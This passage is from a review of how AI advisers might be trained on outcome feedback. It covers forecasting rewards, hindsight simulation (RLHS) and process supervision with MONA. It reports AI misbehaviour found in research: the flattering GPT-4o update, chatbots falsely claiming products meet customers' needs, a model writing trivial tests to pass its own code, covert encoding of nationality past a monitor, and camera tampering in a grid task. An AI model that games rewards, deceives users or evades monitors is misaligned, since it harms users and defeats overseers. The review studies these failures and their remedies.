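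Zhang and Stadie also show why a small leak matters. Suppose an honest forecast would be 0.6 and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.16. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the score falls to 0.04, which achieves 75% of the possible improvement. They recommend looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with an older one whose training data cannot contain the answers. Using these methods, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. Developers can therefore measure leakage, and the risk of it does not by itself discredit the gains from training.

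### A tilt towards the near future

Developers can train only on questions that have resolved, so most training questions are ones that resolve quickly. *Future-as-Label* covers events from days to several weeks ahead. *FutureWorld* uses questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. Forecasting tomorrow's temperature mostly requires finding a good weather report, so it is poor practice for judging whether a new drug will still be in use in five years.

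Training on questions in date order makes the tilt towards short-term forecasts worse. If a model trains on who won an election before it is asked who will win the primaries, it already has the answer. Developers can prevent this by sorting the questions by date, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then always learns what happened last week before it forecasts this week, so it only practises forecasting a short way ahead.

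Questions from a short training period also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. The training forecasts in *Future-as-Label* run from July 2024 to January 2025, a period that includes one American presidential election. Hundreds of questions about politics and the economy may have depended on that one result. A model that happened to lean towards the winner would have earned high rewards on all of them. Such questions can't be counted separately towards the 84 needed to expose an overconfident forecaster, because those 84 have to be independent.

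### Rewards before the event

For questions that take years, a developer can reward forecasts for agreeing with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists rules that any set of probabilities should obey. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. If one event implies another, it can't be more likely than the other. For any two events,

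$$P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ or } B) + P(A \text{ and } B)$$

Forecasts that break such a rule score worse than some consistent alternative, whatever the outcome. If a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning, its two Brier scores add up to 0.41 if she wins and 0.61 if she loses. Changing the forecasts to 55% and 45% lowers the total by 0.005 in both cases, so the developer knows before anyone votes that the change is an improvement. Lee and colleagues report that the winner of one Metaculus contest for AI systems succeeded partly by asking its model about related possibilities together.

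But consistency is a very weak reward on its own, because a model that answers 50% to every question passes all four checks. It can only supplement a reward that depends on what happens in the world.

Another option is to score a forecast against other forecasts. Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021, in which each group of forecasters tries to predict another capable group's forecasts. If a strong panel's forecast is 0.7, a model that says 0.9 immediately receives a penalty of $(0.9 - 0.7)^2$, or 0.04. If the panel is right, this penalty is exactly the avoidable part of the Brier score, without the randomness of the outcome.

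*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to this kind of scoring, to a proper score based on outcomes, or to no score. People scored against other forecasts were clearly more accurate than those with no score and slightly less accurate than those scored on outcomes, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. The review notes that the set-up was simpler than full reciprocal scoring. The subjects were also people, who had not been trained against the panel for thousands of rounds.

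Market prices can serve as the panel. Levy trained models on the prices of 512 busy Polymarket questions instead of their outcomes, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Because the price was both the reward and the standard, this result shows only how well the model imitated the market. If the market price implies 50% and the true chance is 70%, a model that correctly predicts 70% loses 0.04. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest combining prices with outcomes, and relying more on prices when similar events are rare. They also suggest scoring a forecast against a later price, which reflects news that came out after the forecast. *ForecastBench* (2024), a regularly updated test of AI forecasters, similarly uses market information to estimate performance on questions that are still open.

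### Start-ups that take ten years to succeed

Some outcomes have no market price and no resolution date soon enough for a developer to wait for. Investors may not know for seven to ten years whether a new company was a good choice. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) replaces that outcome with one that arrives in three months. Y Combinator, an American programme for start-ups, funds about 200 companies at a time and presents them to investors at its Demo Day. The test is to predict which companies will be in the top 10% just before Demo Day.

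Benhenda ranks the companies by a "Pre-Demo Day Score", which uses published business results where they exist and mentions on Google where they don't. He chose the weights by judgement: 1 for revenue, 0.40 for active users and 0.15 for sign-ups. Growth of 50% a month multiplies a company's score by six. Only 11 of the 196 companies in the batch he studied had published business results, so nearly all the scores measure publicity.

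His simplest forecasting method ranks companies by how often Google mentioned them before they applied. It picked 14 of the top 20, but this result is partly circular because the method uses earlier publicity to predict later publicity. It also found 6 of the 11 companies with business results, which is better evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether the score predicts which companies succeed after ten years. A model trained on the score would learn to find start-ups that attract attention early, and it would miss companies like the five this method missed, which sell specialised software to a few businesses.

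Benhenda plans to learn the weights from earlier batches, whose long-term results are known. This would turn the score into a surrogate index like those the online services use, but based on a few hundred companies per year instead of millions of users.

### Why a good forecaster may be a poor adviser

All of these methods assume that outcomes are what *Future-as-Label* calls "independent of the model". Whether or not a central bank cuts interest rates, developers can use the result to score a forecast of 10% as well as one of 90%. But advice is meant to change what happens. If a doctor follows a recommendation to operate, nobody learns how the patient would have done without surgery. Developers therefore lose the big advantage of forecasting, because they can't use one patient's outcome to score 16 different recommendations.

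A forecast can also be accurate without helping with the decision. A model might learn that 30% of patients with a certain condition return to hospital within a month, and score as well as anyone could, but the doctor wants to know what would lower that rate.

Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts becomes risky if people act on them. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges for AI forecasting. Suppose a company has an even chance of surviving the year. The best possible forecast then has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If a trusted model forecasts a 95% chance of failure and lenders withdraw as a result, the company's chance of failing may rise to 95%, which would lower the expected score to about 0.05. The score improves when events become more predictable, whether they are good or bad. A model could learn to exploit this if it is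 trained on live forecasts that many people read, but not if it is trained on past events, which it can't affect.

### Conditional forecasts

One partial remedy is to ask the model for a forecast for each option. The model estimates the chance of recovery with drug A and with drug B, and the doctor can choose the drug with the higher chance. The developer scores only the forecast for the drug the patient took. This makes the model's advice depend on outcomes, but it reintroduces bias from the hidden reasons behind past choices. If doctors give drug A to the sickest patients, the most accurate forecasts may be 60% for A and 80% for B even though A is better for everyone.

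Consistency checks exist for conditional forecasts too, but they can't show which option is better. If half of the patients take drug A, the other half take drug B, and 70% of all patients recover, then forecast recovery rates of 60% for A and 80% for B are consistent, but so are 80% for A and 60% for B.

Scoring only the chosen option can even reward bad advice. Suppose option A would succeed 60% of the time and option B 10% of the time. If the model reports these probabilities honestly, the user chooses A, and the average Brier score is 0.24. If the model instead says that A has a 5% chance, the user chooses B, and the average score is 0.09, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, so the model scores better by steering the user to the worse option.

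Making some choices at random fixes this. Suppose the user follows the better forecast in 90% of cases and takes the other option in a random 10%, and the developer divides each score by the chance that the user would take that option. On average, each forecast then counts in full, however rarely the user takes that option. Honest forecasts have a total expected score of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, where lower is better, and the false forecast for A raises the total to 0.63. Random choice also removes the hidden reasons for choosing one option over another. However, someone has to accept the worse-looking option one time in ten, which is reasonable for website layout but not for surgery.

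Past experiments avoid that problem because both options have already been tried. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which Wen and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two research ideas would do better on a standard test. Systems without special training did no better than chance. After training on 7,000 pairs, a model chose correctly for 77% of 1,500 later pairs. This is close to advice, since a researcher with time for only one idea could act on the answer. A developer could build similar questions from medical trials whose results were reported after the model's training data ended, asking which of two randomly assigned treatments had the better result. The answers would show which treatment worked better on average in a trial, but the model would still have to judge whether the patient it is advising is similar to the patients in that trial.

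## Simulated outcomes: feedback after hindsight

The feedback on advice that is easiest to collect is a rating from the person who asked for it. ChatGPT collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on its answers, and shopping assistants ask for a rating when the conversation ends. These ratings arrive within seconds and in large numbers, and for some requests they measure quality fairly well. Someone who asks for a birthday poem, for example, can see the whole result when she rates it.

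Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy rates the conversation before the television arrives. His rating depends on how good he expects the television to be, and much of what he knows about it came from the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating either by recommending a good television or by raising his expectations. Ratings can also be uninformative when nobody is inflating them. In Nairobi, median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 both with and without the tool.

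### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In its first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term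 feedback".

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among other measures, so this one partly measured the same reaction that training had rewarded.

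OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account does not compare the model with a version trained without the votes. The incident therefore shows that a flattering model can pass a test based on user reactions, but it does not show how much of the flattery the votes caused.

### Acting first, rating afterwards

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of early ratings directly and proposed a remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main experiment trains a chatbot that advises shoppers. Each case has four steps:

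1. The chatbot receives a table with the price and eight features of three products. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them.
2. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. She talks to the chatbot, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
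4. The customer gives feedback on the service, knowing the result.

Training on immediate feedback skips the third step. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, simulated the outcomes and played the customer. As the customer, it compared the service at two stores and chose the better one. The training data consisted of 10,000 of these comparisons.

In one of the paper's examples, the customer wants 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions has it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claims that options A and C do. A customer who believes this will be pleased until the television arrives, so the false claim earns a high reward if she gives feedback immediately and a low one if she gives it after delivery. The chatbot trained with hindsight tells her that none of the options meets her requirement.

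### How much the customer finds out

A customer with partial hindsight learns only some of the facts, such as the features of the television she bought, while one with oracle hindsight learns all of them, including facts about the products she turned down. Partial hindsight is more realistic, since few people who buy a television go back and check the ones they didn't choose.

Partial hindsight also leaves a loophole, which Liang and colleagues illustrate with a dishwasher. A customer needs adjustable racks and wants the lowest price. Options A and B both have adjustable racks, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight tells her that only A is suitable. She buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and has no reason to complain because she doesn't know she paid $180 too much. Oracle hindsight would reveal option B and create an incentive for the chatbot to mention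 it.

Real outcomes can't show how the same patient would have fared under each treatment, because a patient who has surgery can't also go without it. A simulator can run the same case both ways and compare the results, which would show the effect of the surgery if the simulations were accurate.

### Why the adviser's own model can supply the outcome

Let $s$ stand for the facts that decide how a purchase turns out, and $z$ for the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $U(s,z)$ is the utility she can expect from her own later choices if the facts are $s$. Immediate feedback rewards

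$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\, U(s,z)$$

where $b(s \mid z)$ is the probability that the customer assigns to $s$ after talking to the chatbot. Hindsight simulation replaces her belief with the simulator's probability $P_W(s)$:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P_W(s)\, U(s,z)$$

The chatbot's words change $z$. In the first formula, they affect both what the customer does and how well she expects it to turn out. In the second, they affect only what she does.

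Suppose the product table doesn't list a television's resolution, and the simulator puts the chance of 8K at 10%. A purchase is worth 1 if the television has 8K and −1 if not, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the chatbot convinces her that the chance is 90%, she buys. The foresight value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so immediate feedback rewards the exaggeration. The hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

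An inaccurate simulator can still discourage the exaggeration. If it wrongly estimates the chance at 20%, the hindsight value is −0.6 instead of −0.8, and the chatbot still does better by being honest. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that the adviser's own model can supply the simulation. The simulator's errors do not depend on what the adviser tells the user, so the adviser gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations. This requires that the conversation can't influence the simulator, so they suggest leaving it out of the simulator's prompt.

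They also prove a result about how far ahead the hindsight has to look. It assumes that the utility gained at each step lies between a minimum $\underline{r}$ and a maximum $\bar{r}$, with a discount factor $\gamma$. If the rater sees $N$ steps after the advice, her estimate of the difference in utility between two pieces of advice is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r}-\underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

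For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the largest possible error is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight and less than 0.05 with 50.

The theorem then assumes that the rater chooses between two outcomes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so she usually prefers the better one but makes more mistakes when they are close in value. With enough hindsight, her choices come as close as desired to those she would make after seeing everything that follows. The error bound covers only the effect of the future she hasn't seen, and leaves out errors in the simulation and in her judgment of it.

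### Satisfaction and true utility

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase decision by its true utility, which is −1 if the product lacks the required feature, 0 if the customer buys nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying a suitable television for $1,860 when the cheapest one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023. Satisfaction is also converted to a scale from −1 to 1. The team used PPO and DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

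| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought a product without the feature they needed and would have done better to buy nothing. Their satisfaction was still almost as high as the scale allows. Satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell, so a developer watching only the ratings would have seen constant progress.

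Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO than with DPO. A likely reason is that PPO lets the chatbot try new answers and reinforces whatever scores well, whereas DPO trains it on a fixed set of comparisons.

Partial hindsight made the average utility positive with both methods. A utility of 0.18 is still modest, although the best possible average is below 1 because some customers face three unsuitable products. Using the chatbot's own model as the simulator reduced the gain only slightly, as the theory predicts. The pattern was similar when the team trained Llama-3-8B to recommend restaurants and online courses.

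### Tests on people and other tasks

The customers in these experiments were language models. Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to a version of Llama-3-8B trained with one of the two kinds of feedback. Each participant had a stated requirement, asked about the products and made a pretend purchase. They rated the service before and after learning what they had bought.

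| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Participants who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots about equally. A company comparing them by end-of-conversation ratings would have found no meaningful difference, even though one caused nearly three times as much regret as the other. Across the ten shopping scenarios, the rate of false statements was 80% with immediate feedback and zero with hindsight. The test was small and used prepared replies, but the differences in utility and regret are large.

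The team then tested whether training on shopping had changed the models' honesty elsewhere. On HaluEval, a model has to judge whether a text contains made-up information, and a coin toss would be right half the time:

| Task | Untrained Llama-3-8B | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| Summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |

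Training on immediate feedback removed nearly all of the model's slight ability on two of the three tasks. Hindsight training improved on the untrained model by only 1 to 4 percentage points. In a separate test, the models judged whether uses of personal information were appropriate. The correlation between their judgments and the reference answers was 0.615 before training, 0.603 after immediate feedback and 0.664 after hindsight training. These results are stronger evidence that immediate feedback does damage outside shopping than that hindsight training makes a model more truthful in general.

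### When the simulator is wrong

Shopping is easy to simulate because the customer has one clear requirement and the researchers' product table usually shows whether a television meets it. To simulate the result of treating back pain, a model has to predict how the patient's body will respond, whether she will follow the advice and how much pain she would have had without treatment.

The adviser can't change the simulator's errors, but it can steer users towards choices whose benefits the simulator overestimates. Suppose a simulator gives a supplement a 60% chance of relieving back pain and an exercise programme a 50% chance, when the true chances are 20% and 50%. An adviser trained on the simulated outcomes will learn to recommend the supplement, even if it never exaggerates the simulator's predictions. Patients who follow its advice will get relief much less often than if they had exercised.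 Hindsight simulation removes the reward for raising false hopes in users, but not the reward for exploiting the simulator's errors.

Keeping the conversation away from the simulator is also harder outside shopping. The facts about a television are in a table, but the facts about a patient come mostly from what she tells the adviser. Without the conversation, the simulator would lack facts such as her pregnancy or her use of a blood thinner, but including it may also expose the simulator to the adviser's claim that the treatment is safe. A developer could pass on only the patient's statements, although she may repeat what the adviser has just told her.

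The simulated user is another source of error. Liang and colleagues checked theirs by having 30 people judge each of ten shopping scenarios. The model picked the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to measure agreement with the majority precisely. A model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 attempts.

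Predicting individuals is harder than predicting a majority. In an experiment on persuading buyers, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini predicted buyers' responses correctly 61.6% of the time, and was right more than half the time for 79.2% of the buyers. If its predictions were used as rewards, its errors could lead training to favour arguments that work on simulated buyers but not on real ones.

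Simulated people can also respond too readily to correction. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested models playing students with a particular misconception. After feedback, the models tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem again, and even feedback aimed at a different mistake could make them change their answer. A simulated patient with the same fault might accept a treatment she was supposed to distrust, and the simulation would then overrate advice that many real patients would ignore.

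Developers can check this part of the simulation against real conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a test on 4,000 conversations that were not in the simulator's training data. The simulator processed the conversation so far and generated the next response at 9,484 points where the researchers had a measure of the real user's reaction. The researchers compared the simulator's ratings with those reactions. This tests how well the simulator predicts users' reactions to a chatbot's answer, but it can't show whether the advice worked later.

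Training on resolved forecasting questions might improve simulators, although most of these questions concern events that the forecaster's advice can't affect. The hardest outcomes to simulate are those that doctors can't predict, such as the effect of a different vasopressor dose in sepsis. A simulator trained on hospital records would also inherit the hidden bias in doctors' choices of dose. So simulated hindsight is most reliable where the outcome is easy to check, but a developer may not need a simulator for long in those cases.

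### Judging a decision by luck

Even a perfectly simulated outcome can mislead the person who sees it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both cases.

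People tend to rate a decision higher when it turns out well, an effect called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked students to rate seven pairs of medical decisions that differed only in the result. The students rated the successful decision higher in 44% of the comparisons and the failed one higher in 9%. The true effect may be larger, because each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answers.

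Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people who each saw only one result. The average rating was 1.78 among those told that the operation had succeeded and 0.68 among those told that it had failed. Telling raters to ignore the outcome may not remove this difference, because the averages were still 1.71 and 0.96 among the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count in such judgements.

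Hindsight can still be useful, because an outcome can reveal what the adviser knew. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who lacks some of the decision-maker's information can reasonably learn from the result. For example, when a television arrives without 8K resolution, the customer learns that the chatbot, which had the product table, made a false claim. But a patient's death in an operation with a known 8% risk reveals nothing new about the decision. Liang and colleagues' shopping tests consist almost entirely of cases like the television, so their results can't show how hindsight training handles luck.

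### Averaging over many simulated outcomes

A simulator can produce a thousand outcomes for the same advice, instead of the single outcome a real patient has. In the replication, when the physician made the decision, ratings averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. If 8% of simulated operations fail, a reward based on one simulated outcome would be 1.81 in 92% of cases and 0.45 in the rest. Averaged over many simulations, the reward would settle at about 1.70, regardless of any one simulated patient's outcome. Liang and colleagues' method has a similar effect across the whole of training because it keeps sampling new outcomes, but each rating still depends on the chance result of one simulation.

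Averaging removes the effect of luck, but it gives the right reward only if the ratings are proportional to how good or bad the outcomes are. A five-point scale can't express how much worse a death is than a disappointing result. Suppose treatment X cures 95% of patients and kills 5%, while treatment Y leaves every patient slightly short of a cure. If raters give 5 for a cure, 4.5 for nearly a cure and 1 for a death, X averages 4.8 and Y averages 4.5. The adviser would learn to recommend X, which most people would consider much too dangerous.

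Comparisons like those in the shopping experiment have the same fault. If the rater sees one simulated patient for each treatment, she will prefer X in 95% of the pairs, and more pairs will only confirm that percentage. A developer can avoid this by scoring each outcome on a scale with no upper or lower limit and averaging the scores. A death can then count for hundreds of times as much as a small shortfall.

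Another option is to show the rater a summary of all the simulated outcomes, for example that 950 of 1,000 patients recovered and 50 died. She would then judge the risk the adviser took without reacting to a single lucky or unlucky patient. Neither the values nor the summary would correct errors in the simulator. If it sets the risk of death from a bypass at 2% when the true risk is 8%, a thousand simulated operations will produce about 20 deaths instead of 80, and the rater will approve operations she should have questioned.

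## Approving steps instead of rewarding results

Simulated hindsight still rewards advice for its results. A developer can instead base the reward only on an overseer's immediate approval of each step the system proposes, such as ordering a blood test or searching for studies.

### The case for supervising process

The research organisation Ought argued for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022). Some of the tasks where people most need help have very long horizons, such as predicting the long-term consequences of vaccines or choosing government policies. Outcome data for these tasks is expensive or even impossible to collect. By contrast, a system that tries to keep people watching videos, or to persuade them in a short conversation, gets feedback within minutes. So if developers can train only on outcomes, AI will become good at engagement and persuasion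 sooner than at long-range planning.

Ought also argues that systems will eventually game outcome measures. Corrupting the measure might be easier for a capable system than doing the task.

People already trust some work before they see its results. Ought's example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought wants to break long tasks into short steps that each make sense alone, so that people can demonstrate or check them. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements could first specify the kind of iron and the benefit she hopes for, then search for studies. For each study, she would check whether the participants resemble her, whether it was a randomized trial and whether it has serious flaws. A reviewer can check these points in minutes, whereas the supplements' effect on her may take months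 to appear.

Ought describes a compromise for a business adviser. A human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges the options in advance. A program that predicts long-term results then chooses among those the supervisor considers about equally good.

### Experiments on mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using math problems where they could check both. They found that rewarding correct final answers was an efficient way to get them, but that getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps or a close approximation to it. They recommend outcome feedback when a developer has a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback otherwise. Most advice lacks such a measure, so their recommendation favors process feedback for it, but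 they noted that nobody had yet tested some of the reasons for preferring process feedback.

Lightman and colleagues got a stronger result in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). A small model wrote up to 200 solutions to each problem. The team then trained several reward models, programs that score solutions, on the same solutions but with different labels. Labels on each step worked better than labels on the final answer at every amount of data the team tested.

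Checking only the final answer gives credit to solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues thought their dataset probably exaggerated this weakness, so they tried a fairer form of outcome feedback, using the large model that had labelled the steps to judge each solution as a whole. This worked better than checking answers but not as well as labelling steps. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports that reward models trained on steps reached 78.2% accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

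### What mathematics has and advice lacks

Labelling steps by hand is slow, so later researchers often derived the labels from final answers. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one such method, Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue many times from the same step and checks how often the continuations reach the correct answer. If six of eight do, the step could score 0.75. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) instead gives a large model the correct final answer when it labels each step. A smaller model trained on those labels also receives the answer when it checks new work.

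Advice has no answer key of this kind. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when AI agents carry out tasks, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. These estimates have all the problems of using outcomes as rewards. To score "order a chest X-ray" the way Math-Shepherd scores a line of algebra, a developer would have to treat the same patient eight times from that point on, or simulate those treatments.

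Programs that judge steps also have trouble with unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings by Zheng and colleagues that existing step reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in two standard datasets, and that they did worse than language models asked to criticise each step.

Mechanical checks are more dependable where they exist. *LeanPRM* takes its step labels from Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Software could also check a dose calculation or confirm that a cited trial exists, but it can't check whether a patient should wait a week before surgery, because the answer depends on what would happen during that week. The mathematics experiments are therefore good evidence for step feedback when a reviewer can see whether a step is right, but to judge much of the advice these systems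 give, the reviewer has to predict what a step will lead to.

### Crediting each step on its own

Even with feedback on each step, a system can use an early step to make later rewards easier to earn. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow. In *MONA* (short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed no longer crediting actions with later rewards.

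In situation $s_i$, ordinary training looks for the action $a_i$ with the highest value of

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where the sum covers all later rewards, discounted by $\gamma$. MONA looks for the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. She gives this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In practice, a developer can cut each recorded sequence of actions into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and apply the usual update.

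Suppose a company's AI adviser first proposes how to measure the success of an advertising campaign and then plans the campaign. The overseer approves or disapproves of the measure, and the measured result is the reward for the plan:

| Proposed measure | Approval of the measure | Reward for the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to new customers | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Visits to the website | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

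Without discounting, ordinary training credits the first step with the total, so the adviser learns to propose counting website visits, which cheap advertisements can raise. MONA credits the first step only with the approval, so the adviser learns to propose counting sales.

The overseer only had to prefer the better measure, without noticing that website visits are easy to inflate. To get the same result from ordinary training, she would have to lower her approval of website visits by at least another 0.2, and she wouldn't know this unless she foresaw how much the plan would gain. But if she had rated website visits at 0.8, MONA would have trained the adviser to propose them too.

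Unlike potential-based shaping in sepsis care, approval can change which policy is best, because later rewards have no effect on earlier steps in MONA.

Some chatbot training already works in roughly this way. David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that training on human feedback typically optimizes a single response. MONA therefore matters mainly for advisers that work in several steps, such as collecting information, summarising it and then making a recommendation.

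### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA on three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness but not for thoroughness. The main reward for the program was the share of these tests it passed.

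The team ran each method ten times. Ordinary training earned higher rewards than MONA but produced worse programs, as judged by separate tests that the model never saw. Under ordinary training, the model had learned to write very easy tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to show improvement. The score for the tests also counted only a tenth as much as the score for the program, so the model lost little reward by writing poor tests.

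Filan asked why MONA didn't also lead to easy tests, since an easy test can be correct. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He expects human overseers to do the same, because ten nearly identical tests look odd. This is plausible, but it means MONA's success depended partly on the overseer's own preferences.

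In the second experiment, the model summarised an invented loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the highest possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

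MONA reached about 0.4, and ordinary training scored higher. A monitor penalized summaries that hinted at nationality, but its average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both methods. When the researchers then changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's barely changed. Ordinary training had taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor didn't detect.

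The team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still conveyed nationality covertly. The monitor's feedback therefore had little influence, and the benefit of MONA came mainly from not rewarding the summary for the later decision. The summaries were still useful because, as Lindner explained, each application contained only five to ten relevant facts and the model could repeat them all. Summarising a long medical file is harder, since the model would have to learn from the approval what to leave out.

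The third experiment used a much simpler program on a 4×4 grid. It earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box, but the program could interfere with the camera and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives final figures from data that the team released:

| Training | Interfered with the camera | Did the task as intended |
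|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval in this experiment came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, so the overseer knew the solution. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval. The program then had to take more future steps into account to do the task well, but even with large errors, the team could find a number of steps that gave good performance without interference. In another test, MONA removed the undesired behaviour from a program that had started out interfering every time.

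### When approval depends on results

An overseer might want to improve her approval by checking what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. A second model, which was not being trained, read each summary and made the decision, and the success of that decision became the approval for the summary. Training still credited only one step at a time, but the approval now depended on the result. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the second model responded to it.

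Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank methods of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to predict how well she could finish the task herself after the proposed step. A less restrictive method, which they expect to be right in many cases, is to predict how useful the step will be if the system continues the task. A prediction market is riskier, since traders might notice that a summary leads to high rewards without caring why. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier still. The method that depends most on outcomes is to wait for the real result and use it as the approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

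By this standard, labels like Math-Shepherd's don't count as approval, because they come from outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the simulated hindsight of Liang and colleagues addresses flattery, which happens within a single answer, but warn that such feedback can still encourage undesired plans that take several steps.

Heath studied this ranking in the grid task. He confirmed the original contrast from the released data without repeating the full training. He then replaced the perfect approval with approval learned from examples. One small model estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, another did the same for the undesired behaviour, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best version never interfered with the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

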